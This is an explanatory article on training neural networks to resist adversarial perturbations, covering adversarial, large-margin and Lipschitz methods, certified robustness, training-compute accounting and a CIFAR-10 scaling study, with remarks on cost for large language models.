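# Training neural networks to be robust: adversarial, large-margin and Lipschitz methods, and their cost for large language models

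## What robust training aims at and how its cost is counted

Robust training is a family of methods for training neural networks so that small, deliberately chosen changes to an input do not change the output. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Ordinary training adjusts them until the network gives the right answers on typical examples. The network can still fail on an input that differs from a typical one by an amount no person would notice. Researchers have tried three main remedies. Adversarial training trains the network on inputs that an attack algorithm has altered to make it fail. Large-margin training keeps the boundary where the prediction flips far from the training examples. Training under a Lipschitz constraint limits how fast the output can change as the input changes. Most of this work began on small image classifiers,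 and many people regard it as impractical for very large models. Whether they are right depends on what each method guarantees and how many arithmetic operations it requires, most of which can be estimated by hand.

### Adversarial examples

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) named the phenomenon in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They took an image that a network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change, in Euclidean distance, that would make the network assign a wrong label they had chosen. Finding the exact smallest change is hard for a deep network, so they approximated it with a standard optimisation routine. This succeeded on every network and every image they tried. On AlexNet, an early deep network for classifying photographs, the average change over 64 images was 0.0065 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 255 brightness steps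 in an ordinary image file. AlexNet classified the altered pictures they printed as ostriches, whatever the originals showed.

Random noise does far less damage than deliberate changes. Szegedy and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits. The digits were hardly readable, yet a network still got 51% of them right. Deliberate changes about one sixteenth that size brought accuracy to zero. Such changes also carried over between networks, so an attacker can do damage without access to the network under attack. The researchers trained two networks on separate halves of the data, made adversarial examples for one, enlarged the distortion to 0.1 and fed them to the other, which misclassified 43% of them. Random noise of that size caused an error rate of 2.7%.

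In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) attributed adversarial examples to the networks' linear behaviour, whereas earlier explanations had pointed to nonlinearity and overfitting. Simple arithmetic makes this plausible. A linear score multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the products. If an attacker moves every value by 0.01 in the direction of its weight's sign, every product rises slightly and the increases add up. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so the score shifts by about 31 times the average size of a weight, although no pixel has changed visibly. With random noise, the increases and decreases mostly cancel.

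Szegedy and colleagues also used the Lipschitz constant to measure the fragility of a whole network. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the smallest number L such that the output never changes by more than L times the change in the input. For a smooth function with a single output, it equals the largest norm of the gradient, which is the steepest slope anywhere, as the review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) explains. For multiplication by a weight matrix, it equals the matrix's spectral norm, or largest singular value, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any vector. Layers act one after another, so multiplying their Lipschitz constants gives a Lipschitz bound, a proved upper limit on the constant of the whole network.

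AlexNet has eight such layers, with bounds between 2.75 and 11. None of these looks alarming alone. Their product is about 790,000.

That figure may be far above the true value, because the direction one layer stretches most need not be the direction the next layer stretches most. Szegedy and colleagues noted that a large bound does not prove that adversarial examples exist, but said that a small one guarantees that none can appear. That guarantee needs a condition, which the derivation below gives. They suggested penalising each layer's bound during training. In the same paper, they mixed adversarial examples into the training set of a small MNIST network and got a lower test error. The paper therefore outlines two of the main approaches to robust training.

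### Robust and provably robust

Any claim of robustness needs a perturbation budget, ε, which is the largest change an attacker may make to an input, measured in a stated norm or distance. The number means little without the norm. For example, a limit of 8/255 on the change to each pixel value lets an attacker move a 32 × 32 colour image by up to 1.74 in Euclidean distance. This is about twelve times the Euclidean budget of 36/255, or about 0.14, that researchers commonly use when they try to prove that classifiers are robust.

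Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network classifies correctly under every change within the budget. Researchers cannot try every change, so in practice they run the best attacks they know and measure the share of inputs still classified correctly. This gives an upper bound on robust accuracy, since a stronger attack might cause more errors. Certified robust accuracy is a lower bound. It is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which a proof shows that no change within the budget alters the prediction.

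In *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial on networks with built-in guarantees, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) stress that robustness and certifiability are logically independent. A network may be hard to fool without there being a way to prove it. A linear classifier is easy to certify, because a formula gives the exact distance from any input to its decision boundary, but if those distances are tiny, the proofs cover only tiny perturbations. For deep networks with ReLU activations (a common nonlinearity that replaces negative numbers with zero), deciding exactly whether a perturbation within a given budget can change a prediction is NP-complete, so the computation required can grow very quickly with network size. Practical certificates instead give a radius within which the prediction provably holds, though the true safe distance may be larger.

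A certificate proves only that a prediction is stable, so a network can be confidently wrong throughout the certified region. Certified robust accuracy therefore counts only correct predictions. The certificate is also reliable only if the software implements the proof correctly. Brau and colleagues describe how one team examined the reference program for a well-known certification method and built a case in which the program certified 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks found more adversarial examples inside that radius than the figure allows.

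### The training objective

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote the aim of robust training as one optimisation problem:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S}\ \ell(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

θ is the network's parameters, x is an input and y is its correct label. 𝒟 is the data distribution, and 𝔼 is the average over it. The attacker's change to the input is δ, and S is the set of changes within the budget. The loss ℓ grows as the network's answer gets worse. The inner part of the formula selects the allowed change that most increases the loss on each input, and the outer part selects the parameters that minimize the average of these worst-case losses. Ordinary training uses the same formula, but S contains only δ = 0.

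If the worst-case loss were close to zero, no allowed change could fool the network. But adversarial training only approximates the inner problem, which has many separate peaks. It usually does this by projected gradient descent (PGD), an attack that takes repeated gradient steps on the input and returns to the allowed region after each. The loss the attack reaches is at most the true maximum. Adversarial training therefore pushes down a lower bound on the worst case, as Brau and colleagues point out, and does not prove that the network is robust. For the outer problem, the training program replaces each input with its attacked version and takes an ordinary training step. The extra computation per step is the computation needed for the attack.

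Another way to handle the inner problem is to calculate an upper bound on the loss that any attack within the budget could cause and minimise that bound. If the calculation is sound, it proves that no such attack can push the loss above the bound. The calculation requires relating the size of an input change to how much that change can raise the loss.

### From margin to guarantee

A classifier gives each class a score, or logit, and predicts the class with the highest one. The output margin is the gap between the correct class's logit and the highest other logit. The input margin is the distance from an input to the nearest point where the prediction changes. Only the input margin measures robustness, but a single run of the network gives just the output margin. The Lipschitz constant converts the output margin into a lower limit on the input margin, as Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018)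 prove for Euclidean distance in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*.

Suppose an attacker adds δ to an input x. Let a be the amount by which the correct logit falls and b the amount by which the highest other logit rises, so that the output margin shrinks by a + b. A different rival may hold the highest score after the change, but the maximum of several numbers cannot rise by more than the largest single rise among them, so some one rival's logit has risen by at least b. The Lipschitz condition caps the Euclidean length of the whole change in the logits at L‖δ‖, hence a² + b² ≤ (L‖δ‖)². Under that cap the sum a + b is greatest when a and b are equal, and it then comes to √2 × L‖δ‖. Writing M for the output margin:

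$$M(x+\delta)\ \ge\ M(x)-\sqrt{2}\,L\,\lVert\delta\rVert_2 \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad \text{certified radius}=\frac{M(x)}{\sqrt{2}\,L}$$

With L = 1 and an output margin of 0.5, the radius is 0.5/√2, or about 0.35, so no input change shorter than that can alter the prediction. This radius is well above the usual test budget of 0.14, for which a margin of 0.20 would be just enough. The constant √2 depends on the norm. If the budget limits each pixel separately, and L is measured in that same norm, the constant becomes 2.

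The robustness guarantee depends on the ratio of the output margin to L. Multiplying all of a network's logits by ten makes both the output margins and L ten times larger, but leaves the predictions and input margins unchanged. A large output margin is therefore no evidence of robustness until L is known. Brau and colleagues show this on a photograph from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 × 32 colour images. An ordinary classifier, ResNet-56, had an output margin of 10.2 on the photograph, but a change of about 0.07 to the image was enough to reduce that margin to zero. By the inequality above, its Lipschitz constant was therefore at least 100. A network built to have L = 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image, which requires an output margin of only 0.34.

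Dividing the logits by a thousand makes L a thousand times smaller, but it shrinks the margins by the same factor, so nothing is gained. A network that gives every input the same scores has L = 0 and is useless. The 2013 remark about small bounds omits the margin, without which a small bound does not rule out adversarial examples. Similarly, Brau and colleagues note that a network with L = 1 whose training ignored the margin gives certificates that are correct but close to zero.

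In practice L is unknown, so the guarantee has to use an upper bound on it. A loose bound can make the guarantee useless, and researchers then call the bound vacuous. With AlexNet's bound of 790,000, for example, an output margin of 10 certifies a radius of about 0.000009, which is hundreds of times smaller than a change of one brightness step in one pixel.

In a small network after ordinary training, Tsuzuku and colleagues found a median certified radius of 0.012, while the changes an attack needed to fool the network had a median size of 0.97, about eighty times as large. Most of that gap, a factor of 39.9, came from the difference between the calculated bound and the network's actual Lipschitz constant. Using one constant for all inputs instead of a local one for each added a factor of 1.13, and a factor of 1.82 remained. These factors are estimates, because the team used the steepest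 slopes it could find in place of the true constants. The loose bound is hard to avoid, since computing the Lipschitz constant exactly is feasible only for small networks.

Lipschitz-margin training builds the Lipschitz bound, L, into the loss. Before calculating the loss, it adds √2 × c × L to every logit except the correct one, where c is the radius the user wants. The added amount is the most that an attacker limited to perturbations of size up to c could gain for each wrong class, so the resulting loss is an upper limit on the worst case in the min-max problem, provided L is a true upper bound. Minimizing this loss therefore encourages both a small bound and a large margin. The factor of 39.9 fell to 1.42, and the median certified radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02. If c is too large, though, the best solution is a constant function, which is useless, so the user has to trade accuracy against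 robustness when choosing c.

### Counting the cost

The unit of training cost is the floating-point operation, or FLOP, a single addition or multiplication. For language models a simple rule gives the total. Let N be the number of parameters and D the number of tokens, the words and word fragments that the model processes in training. Then

$$\text{training compute}\ \approx\ 6 \times N \times D$$

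*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020)

 derives the factor of 6 from the two halves of a training step. In the forward pass, which turns an input into an output, each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition per token, hence 2N. The backward pass, which works out how to adjust the parameters, costs about twice as much. *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021) gives the reason: each layer needs one set of gradients for its weights and another for its inputs, and each set takes about as much work as the forward pass. A training step therefore costs three units, one forward and two backward, where a unit is 2N per token.

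The rule matches an example from the European Commission, reported in PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The example is a model with 3.8 billion parameters, 3.3 trillion training tokens and 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, which is six times the product of the parameter and token counts.

The factor of 6 is an approximation. It leaves out the part of the attention mechanism (the component that relates tokens to one another) whose computation per token grows with the length of the text, and it fits small models with large vocabularies less well, as *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025) notes. Some training programs also save memory by discarding intermediate results and running the forward pass again, which raises the computation from three units to four. None of this matters much when comparing a method that needs twice as much computation with one that needs a hundred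 times as much, and *ScAn-Bench* (2026) still uses the factor of 6.

The split into units makes the rule useful for robust training. Attacking an input requires a forward pass and the gradient with respect to that input, but not the weight gradients. One gradient step of an attack therefore takes at least two units, or three if the software calculates the weight gradients anyway. These are in addition to the three units for the training step itself.

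How much the extra units matter depends on when a developer adds the defence. Retraining from scratch applies them to all D tokens of pretraining, the long first training on general data. Fine-tuning, the much shorter training that follows on chosen data, applies them to far fewer. If the model in the Commission's example had a fine-tuning run of 100 million tokens, that run would use 1/33,000 of the pretraining compute, and even a tenfold increase would barely change the total. A defence added at run time leaves training compute unchanged but increases the compute needed for every query. Randomized smoothing, for example, runs a classifier on many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote, which yields a guarantee that holds with high probability. With a thousand copies, each answer requires a thousand forward passes.

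Robust training methods can be compared by what they guarantee, how much computation each training step takes, and how much more data or how much larger a model they need. The guarantee may be a proof or a record of attacks survived. Computation per step varies widely. Tsuzuku and colleagues estimate that their Lipschitz calculation adds about as much as one extra example in a batch of tens or hundreds, while training against a many-step attack multiplies the computation for the whole batch. Mądry and colleagues found that networks need significantly more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify unaltered images. These requirements multiply, so a method that doubles the computation per step for a given model size and also needs four times the parameters and four times the data takes 32 times as much computation as ordinary training.

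## Adversarial training of image classifiers

Adversarial training in its present form dates from 2017, when Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD) to attack every training image before each update of the weights. One step of the attack is

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)\Big)$$

Here xᵗ is the image after t steps and α is the step size. The gradient gives the direction in which the loss rises for each pixel value. The attack uses only the gradient's sign, so each value moves up or down by α. The projection Π then returns the image to the allowed region. If the budget limits each pixel value separately, projection clips any change larger than ε back to ε.

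On CIFAR-10 the budget was 8/255 per pixel value, and the attack took seven steps of 2/255 from a random starting point within the budget. Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in trying several starting points at once, because each image gets a new one each time it comes up in training.

Adversarial training lowered their network's accuracy on clean test images from 95.2% to 87.3%. The adversarially trained network classified 50.0% of images correctly under the seven-step attack and 45.8% under a 20-step attack. MNIST was much easier. When the attack could change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the network kept 98.8% accuracy on clean digits and 89.3% under the strongest attack, which took 100 steps from each of 20 starting points. MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank paper, so even a change of 0.3 leaves a digit readable.

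A seven-step attack is useful for training only if it comes close to the highest loss within the perturbation budget. To test whether PGD does, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starting points around each of several test images. The runs ended at many different points, but their final losses were very similar, with no outliers. The team conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find a much higher loss. A rare point with a much higher loss could still exist, and random restarts would probably miss it.

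Some small networks trained against PGD assigned every image to the same class, although ordinary training of the same networks produced accurate classifiers.

The protection fades quickly when attacks exceed the training budget. Shaeiri, Nobahari and Rohban (2020), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Large Perturbations*, tested a CIFAR-10 model trained for 8/255. The model's robust accuracy was 53% at that budget, 18% at 16/255 and 1% at 32/255. Training from scratch at large budgets failed because the loss on attacked images hardly fell. It worked better to start from the weights of the 8/255 model and train for five more epochs (passes through the training data) at the larger budget. At 16/255, this raised robust accuracy from 18% to 32% but lowered clean accuracy from 87% to 75%. At 32/255, the same procedure gave 16% robust accuracy and only 33% clean accuracy.

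### One-step training and gradient masking

The earlier method of Goodfellow and colleagues used a single large step. Their fast gradient sign method (FGSM) starts at the clean image and changes every pixel value by the full budget:

$$\delta=\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

For a linear classifier with two classes, the FGSM perturbation is the most damaging change possible within the budget, since the gradient points the same way everywhere. For a deep network it is an approximation that gets worse as the budget grows. Goodfellow and colleagues trained an MNIST network on the average of the clean loss and the loss on FGSM examples. With a budget of 0.25, its error rate on FGSM examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size had almost no effect: the error rate was 86.2% with one kind of noise and 90.4% with another.

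These figures come from the same one-step attack used in training. Mądry and colleagues found that, at large budgets, networks trained with FGSM had no robustness to PGD. A single step from the clean image produces a very restricted set of examples, and the network can learn to handle those without becoming stable between them and the clean image. At small budgets the loss is often close to linear across the whole allowed region, so one step finds nearly the same examples as many steps would, and FGSM is reasonable to train against.

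A network that resists weak attacks may suffer from gradient masking, in which adversarial examples still exist but the gradients no longer lead an attacker to them. Suppose a program rounds every pixel value to the nearest of ten levels before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually makes no difference after rounding, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere and PGD has no direction to follow. A slightly larger change can still push many pixels to the next level and change the prediction. An attacker can find such changes by ignoring the rounding when calculating gradients, or by making the examples on another network.

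Comparing attacks can reveal gradient masking. An attacker with full access to a network should do at least as much damage as one who can only use examples computed on another network. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes FGSM-trained networks that instead resisted attacks computed on their own gradients better than attacks computed on another network. One attack that defeated them added a random step before the gradient step. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues passes this check, with an accuracy of 50.0% on seven-step examples computed from its own gradients and 64.2% on those computed from a separately trained copy.

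Some published results were clearly impossible. Mądry and colleagues mention a claim of 70% accuracy at a budget of 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker with a budget above 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so the classifier can only guess. The researchers who made the claim had tested only against FGSM.

Masking was common among early defences. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Xing and colleagues, 2019) lists five CIFAR-10 defences of this kind that Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner attacked in 2018. The attacks reduced their robust accuracy to between 0% and 15%, and the defence that kept 15% was tested at only half the usual perturbation budget. PGD training was one of the few defences to withstand the 2018 attacks.

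Researchers responded by standardising the tests. AutoAttack combines four attacks, some of which use the network's gradients while others only query its outputs. It has no settings to tune, so researchers cannot make a defence look better by choosing a poor step size or too few steps. The public leaderboard RobustBench ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports that leaderboard accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 rose from 44% for the 2017 method to 71% for the best model in 2023.

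The 44% is less than two points below the 45.8% that Mądry and colleagues measured with 20 steps of PGD, which supports their conjecture about gradient-based attacks. For networks trained with PGD, the test that takes less compute has continued to give results fairly close to those of the stronger one. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports a difference of about one point between a 40-step PGD attack and AutoAttack.

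### TRADES and the price in clean accuracy

Zhang and colleagues split the robust error into two parts. The natural error is the share of clean inputs that the network gets wrong. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of a point where the prediction changes. The two add up exactly to the robust error. Their method, TRADES, gives each part its own term in the loss:

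$$\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\ell(\theta,x,y)+\beta\max_{\delta\in S}\mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The network's class probabilities for x are p_θ(x). KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much two sets of probabilities differ and is zero when they are equal. The first term rewards correct answers on clean images. The second penalises any change in the output caused by a perturbation within the budget, whether or not the original answer was right. Its weight is β, which Zhang and colleagues write as 1/λ.

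The attack in TRADES therefore searches for the image whose output differs most from the clean output. It does not need the correct label, so the second term can use unlabelled images. The divergence is at its minimum at the clean image, where its gradient is zero, so an attack that started there would not move. To avoid this, TRADES adds a little random noise to the clean image before starting the attack.

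Changing β shows how much clean accuracy the extra robustness costs. Zhang and colleagues trained a mid-sized network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031, which is almost exactly 8/255, and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD:

| Weight β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.3% | 26.5% |
| 0.4 | 87.9% | 41.5% |
| 1 | 87.0% | 44.7% |
| 3 | 83.8% | 49.7% |
| 5 | 81.7% | 50.6% |

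Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by 18 points and lowered clean accuracy by about four, whereas raising it from 1 to 5 increased robust accuracy by six points and lowered clean accuracy by more than five. On MNIST, raising β from 0.1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point. With a larger network and β = 6, TRADES reached 84.9% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 56.6% under 20 steps of PGD, compared with 87.3% and 47.0% for the model of Mądry and colleagues. Increasing the attack on the TRADES model to 1,000 steps lowered its robust accuracy by only 0.2 points.

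Zhang and colleagues also give an example in which no classifier can be both accurate and robust. The inputs are numbers between 0 and 1, and the correct label switches between positive and negative every ε. A classifier that follows this rule makes no errors on unaltered inputs, but an attacker can push any input across a boundary, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always predicts "positive" is wrong half the time, with or without an attack, and no classifier can have a lower robust error.

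The conflict is unavoidable there because an allowed change can turn an input of one class into a genuine input of the other. This usually doesn't happen with photographs. A photograph of a horse generally still looks like a horse after each pixel value changes by at most 8/255, so a classifier that is both accurate and robust on most such images could exist. The CIFAR-10 measurements establish the trade-off only for particular networks, training sets and methods, so they do not show how much of it is inherent in the task.

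### The cost of a training step

An ordinary training step takes three units of computation, where one unit is a forward pass, and each attack step adds about two. Training against an attack with K steps therefore takes 2K + 3 units per weight update, and

$$\text{cost relative to ordinary training}=\frac{2K+3}{3}$$

With the seven steps that Mądry and colleagues used, the factor is 5.7. With the ten steps that later became common, it is 7.7.

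TRADES takes more computation because both the clean and the attacked image contribute to the weight update. The clean image needs its own forward pass and a full backward pass, which adds three units. At ten steps the total is 26 units, or 8.7 times an ordinary step. Bartoldson and colleagues get a factor of 9 because their program runs the clean image forward twice, once to guide the attack and again to calculate the loss. They count 20 units for the attack, one for the first clean pass, two for the forward passes in the loss and four for the backward pass on both images, or 27 in all. They note that a more efficient program could reuse the first clean output, which would reduce the total to 26. An automatic operation counter also gave 27.

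A looser rule gives a factor of K + 1, based on three units for each attack step instead of two. This is right for software that also calculates the weight gradients during each attack step.

| Method | Units per step | Factor at K = 7 | Factor at K = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| PGD training, image gradients only | 2K + 3 | 5.7 | 7.7 |
| TRADES, clean output reused | 2K + 6 | 6.7 | 8.7 |
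| TRADES as Bartoldson and colleagues ran it | 2K + 7 | 7.0 | 9.0 |
| PGD training by the K + 1 rule | 3K + 3 | 8.0 | 11.0 |

Measured training times fall between the two rules' predictions. In *Adversarial Training for Free!*, Shafahi, Xu and colleagues (2019) report 780 minutes for ordinary training on CIFAR-10 and 5,418 minutes for PGD training with seven steps, a factor of 6.9. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, two attack steps multiplied the time by 2.5 and seven steps by 6.4. The more careful formula predicts 2.3 and 5.7, and the K + 1 rule predicts 3 and 8. Training time only approximates the number of operations, since a GPU also spends time moving data, but these measurements make a factor far outside the table's range unlikely.

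### Free adversarial training

The extra computation was a serious obstacle on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs, much larger than those in CIFAR-10. Shafahi and colleagues report that one team used 53 P100 GPUs for adversarial training on it and another used 128 V100s. Even on CIFAR-10, the original seven-step training took about four days on a single Titan X GPU.

Free adversarial training uses the same backward pass to update both the network's weights and the adversarial perturbation. An ordinary training step already computes gradients back through every layer to update the weights, and continuing to the image to get the gradient for the perturbation adds very little computation. The method repeats this on each batch of images m times, so that each image receives m attack steps, and divides the number of passes through the dataset by m to keep the total number of training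 steps the same as in ordinary training. The perturbation left over from one batch becomes the starting point for the next.

With m = 8, free training on CIFAR-10 took 785 minutes, only five more than ordinary training. The network reached 86.0% accuracy on clean images and 46.3% under a 20-step PGD attack with ten restarts. PGD training took about seven times as long and reached 87.3% and 45.5%. On ImageNet, free training reached 40% robust accuracy after two days on four P100s.

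Shafahi and colleagues repeated batches in ordinary training, without any attack, and found that large values of m sharply reduced accuracy. A network that sees the same few images many times in a row may forget what it learned from others. *Dynamic Efficient Adversarial Training Guided by Gradient Magnitude* (2021) attributes the uneven progress of free training with eight repetitions to such forgetting. Researchers still use free training when they need to train robust models with little compute, as in *Defense That Attacks* (2025).

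Whether free training is free also depends on the ordinary training it is compared with. It takes as long as an ordinary run of about 200 epochs, but by 2019 competitors in the DAWNBench speed contest had cut ordinary training on CIFAR-10 to minutes. They used lower-precision arithmetic and short runs in which the learning rate rises and then falls. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) applied the same techniques to adversarial training and measured how long each method took to reach 45% robust accuracy. PGD training needed 10 epochs and free training needed 80, but each PGD epoch took eight times as long, so both took about 17.5 minutes and free training was no longer faster.

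The original program of Mądry and colleagues took almost 83 hours on the same GPU. Most of the saving came from changes unrelated to the attack. With a smaller network, lower-precision arithmetic and a shorter schedule, seven-step training reached roughly the same robust accuracy more than 280 times faster.

### Fast adversarial training and catastrophic overfitting

Wong and colleagues then returned to the one-step attack. They suspected that free training worked mainly because its perturbation did not start from zero, so they started FGSM from a random point within the budget. They also set the step size to 10/255, slightly more than the budget of 8/255, and clipped the result. One-step training then reached 45% robust accuracy in 15 epochs, which took just over six minutes on a single consumer GPU.

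By the formula above, one attack step should multiply the compute by 5/3, or about 1.7. Wong and colleagues give the factor as two. Their one-step training took 1.9 times as long per epoch as free training, whose epochs take about as long as ordinary ones. Their seven-step PGD training took 8.0 times as long per epoch, as the K + 1 rule predicts.

Small changes to the one-step attack made the difference between a robust network and a useless defence. All the networks below used the faster training techniques, and the test was a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts at 8/255:

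| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of 8/255 from the clean image | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12.4 |
| One step of 8/255 from a random start | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12.3 |
| One step of 10/255 from a random start | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12.2 |
| One step of 16/255 from a random start | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12.1 |
| Free training, 8 repetitions | 78.4% | 46.2% | 20.9 |
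| PGD, 7 steps | 82.5% | 50.7% | 68.8 |

In Wong and colleagues' experiments, PGD training ended up 4.6 points more robust than one-step training but took more than five times as long. One-step training is therefore the faster way to reach 45% robust accuracy, but the results do not fully support their conclusion that it is as effective as PGD training.

An earlier form of one-step training had produced masked gradients, so Wong and colleagues used exact verification, which gives stronger evidence of robustness than an attack. They trained small MNIST networks at a budget of 0.3 and computed their robustness at 0.1. The proved accuracy was 96.8% after one-step training and 96.7% after PGD training, so masking cannot explain the result for those networks. Verification at 0.3 took too much computation to finish, and for networks trained on larger images the only evidence comes from attacks.

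On ImageNet, with a perturbation budget of 2/255, one-step training reached 43.4% robust accuracy in 12 hours on four consumer GPUs. Free training reached 43.3% on the same hardware in 52 hours, or 39 hours with mixed-precision arithmetic. Some of the remaining time difference arose because one-step training used smaller images in the early epochs. Free training kept more clean accuracy, 64.4% against 60.9%. At 4/255, robust accuracy fell to about 30% for one-step training and 31% for free training. The first ImageNet runs had needed dozens of GPUs or more, so hardware was no longer the main barrier at these budgets.

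The two zeros in the table are examples of catastrophic overfitting. During training, accuracy against PGD suddenly falls to zero, even on the training images, while clean accuracy stays high. Robust overfitting is a separate, slower problem in which robustness keeps improving on the training images but declines on new ones.

Wong and colleagues attribute the collapse to the narrow range of examples that the attack produces. A single full-size step from the clean image changes each pixel value by exactly +ε, −ε or 0. The network is never trained on the changes in between and can learn to resist only the extreme ones. A step of 16/255 from a random start has a similar effect, because it pushes every value to the edge of the allowed range. A moderate step from a random start leaves many values inside that range. The learning rate and the length of training can also cause the collapse, so it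 can still happen with a random start.

A developer who watches only clean accuracy and accuracy under the training attack may miss catastrophic overfitting. Wong and colleagues recommend periodically running PGD on a small batch of training images and stopping training when accuracy under PGD drops. Stopping early only partly rescued the run with a 16/255 step. Its robust accuracy was 40.4%, and its clean accuracy was 70.9%, about 13 points below that of the run with a 10/255 step. New fast methods are still tested against catastrophic overfitting, which is why *SORA* (2026) includes plain FGSM training among its baselines.

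## How much compute and data robustness takes on CIFAR-10

One-step attacks and shorter schedules greatly reduced the compute needed for adversarial training, but they did not make the trained networks harder to fool. In 2023, ordinary classifiers labelled nearly every CIFAR-10 test image correctly, while the best robust accuracy at 8/255 was 71%. Bartoldson and colleagues investigated whether more compute and data could close that gap. They trained hundreds of networks, fitted a formula to the results and used it to predict how robust networks would be after much larger training runs.

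### The design of the scaling study

The team trained eight WideResNets, a common family of image classifiers, with between 6 million and 316 million parameters. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, far too few for this study, so they used synthetic ones. Most came from diffusion models, which turn random noise into an image step by step. The team used seven generator settings, which produced images of different quality. Four settings produced 100 million images each, and the networks trained on 5, 10, 30, 70 or 100 million of them. The other three produced 30 million each, and the networks trained on 5, 10 or 30 million. This gave 232 combinations of network and training set. A few more runs brought the total to 238, and all the runs together used more than 10²² FLOP.

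In the runs used for the fits, a network saw almost every image only once, so a larger training set meant more distinct images rather than repeats. The team measured image quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones and is zero when they match. The training sets had FIDs from 1.65 (best) to 35.54 (worst).

Every run used TRADES with a ten-step attack, which makes a training step nine times as expensive as an ordinary one. With N parameters and D images seen in training, the total was

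$$\text{training compute}\ \approx\ 7822\times N\times D$$

This estimate was never off by more than 1%. The factor is far above the 6 that applies to language models, and the attack explains only part of the difference. The rest arises because a convolutional network applies each weight at many positions in an image. One WideResNet that Debenedetti and colleagues tested has 266 million parameters and needs 77.6 billion operations to classify one image, or about 292 per parameter, whereas a language model needs two per parameter for each token. Multiplying 292 by the 27 forward passes in a TRADES step gives a factor of about 7,900.

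The fitted formula for the loss on attacked test images, with the published values filled in, is

$$L\ =\ \frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}\ +\ \frac{9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}}\ +\ 0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16}$$

The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the training set grows. The third is a floor that neither change can lower. Poor images raise this floor and make the second term smaller, so adding more of them removes less of the loss.

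Bartoldson and colleagues fitted the size and data terms to runs on the best images, and the two quality exponents to runs on three poorer sets. The formula then predicted the losses on two sets not used in the fit. It did badly only when the team included the worst images. A more complicated formula that also covered those images led to similar conclusions.

### What more compute would buy

For a given amount of compute, the formula gives the best split between network size and data. With good images, the two should grow at about the same rate. By that standard, the previous record holder, from *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang et al., 2023), was too large for its training set. It had 267 million parameters and reached 70.69% under AutoAttack. Bartoldson and colleagues used the same compute to train a network with 79 million parameters on more than three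 times as many images, and reached 71.59%. The smaller network also takes less than a third of the compute to run. Halving the network from its best size raises the training compute needed for the same predicted loss by only about 10%.

Their largest network had 366 million parameters. It was trained on 500 million synthetic images, 300 million of them distinct, with one real CIFAR-10 image for every seven synthetic ones. It classified 93.68% of clean images and 73.71% of attacked images correctly. Training it to sort small images into ten classes took about 1.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, roughly a fiftieth of the compute used to train the 3.8-billion-parameter language model in the European Commission's example.

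To turn losses into accuracies, the team fitted a straight line, accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 L. For the largest network this gives about 74%, close to the measured result. Applying both formulas to larger budgets, with the best split between network and data, gives these robust accuracies:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Best available synthetic images (FID 1.65) | Perfect synthetic images (FID 0) |
|---|---|---|
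| 10²¹ | 73% | 78% |
| 10²⁴ | 79% | 84% |
| 10²⁷ | 82% | 87% |
| 10³⁰ | 83% | 89% |
| No limit | 84% | 90% |

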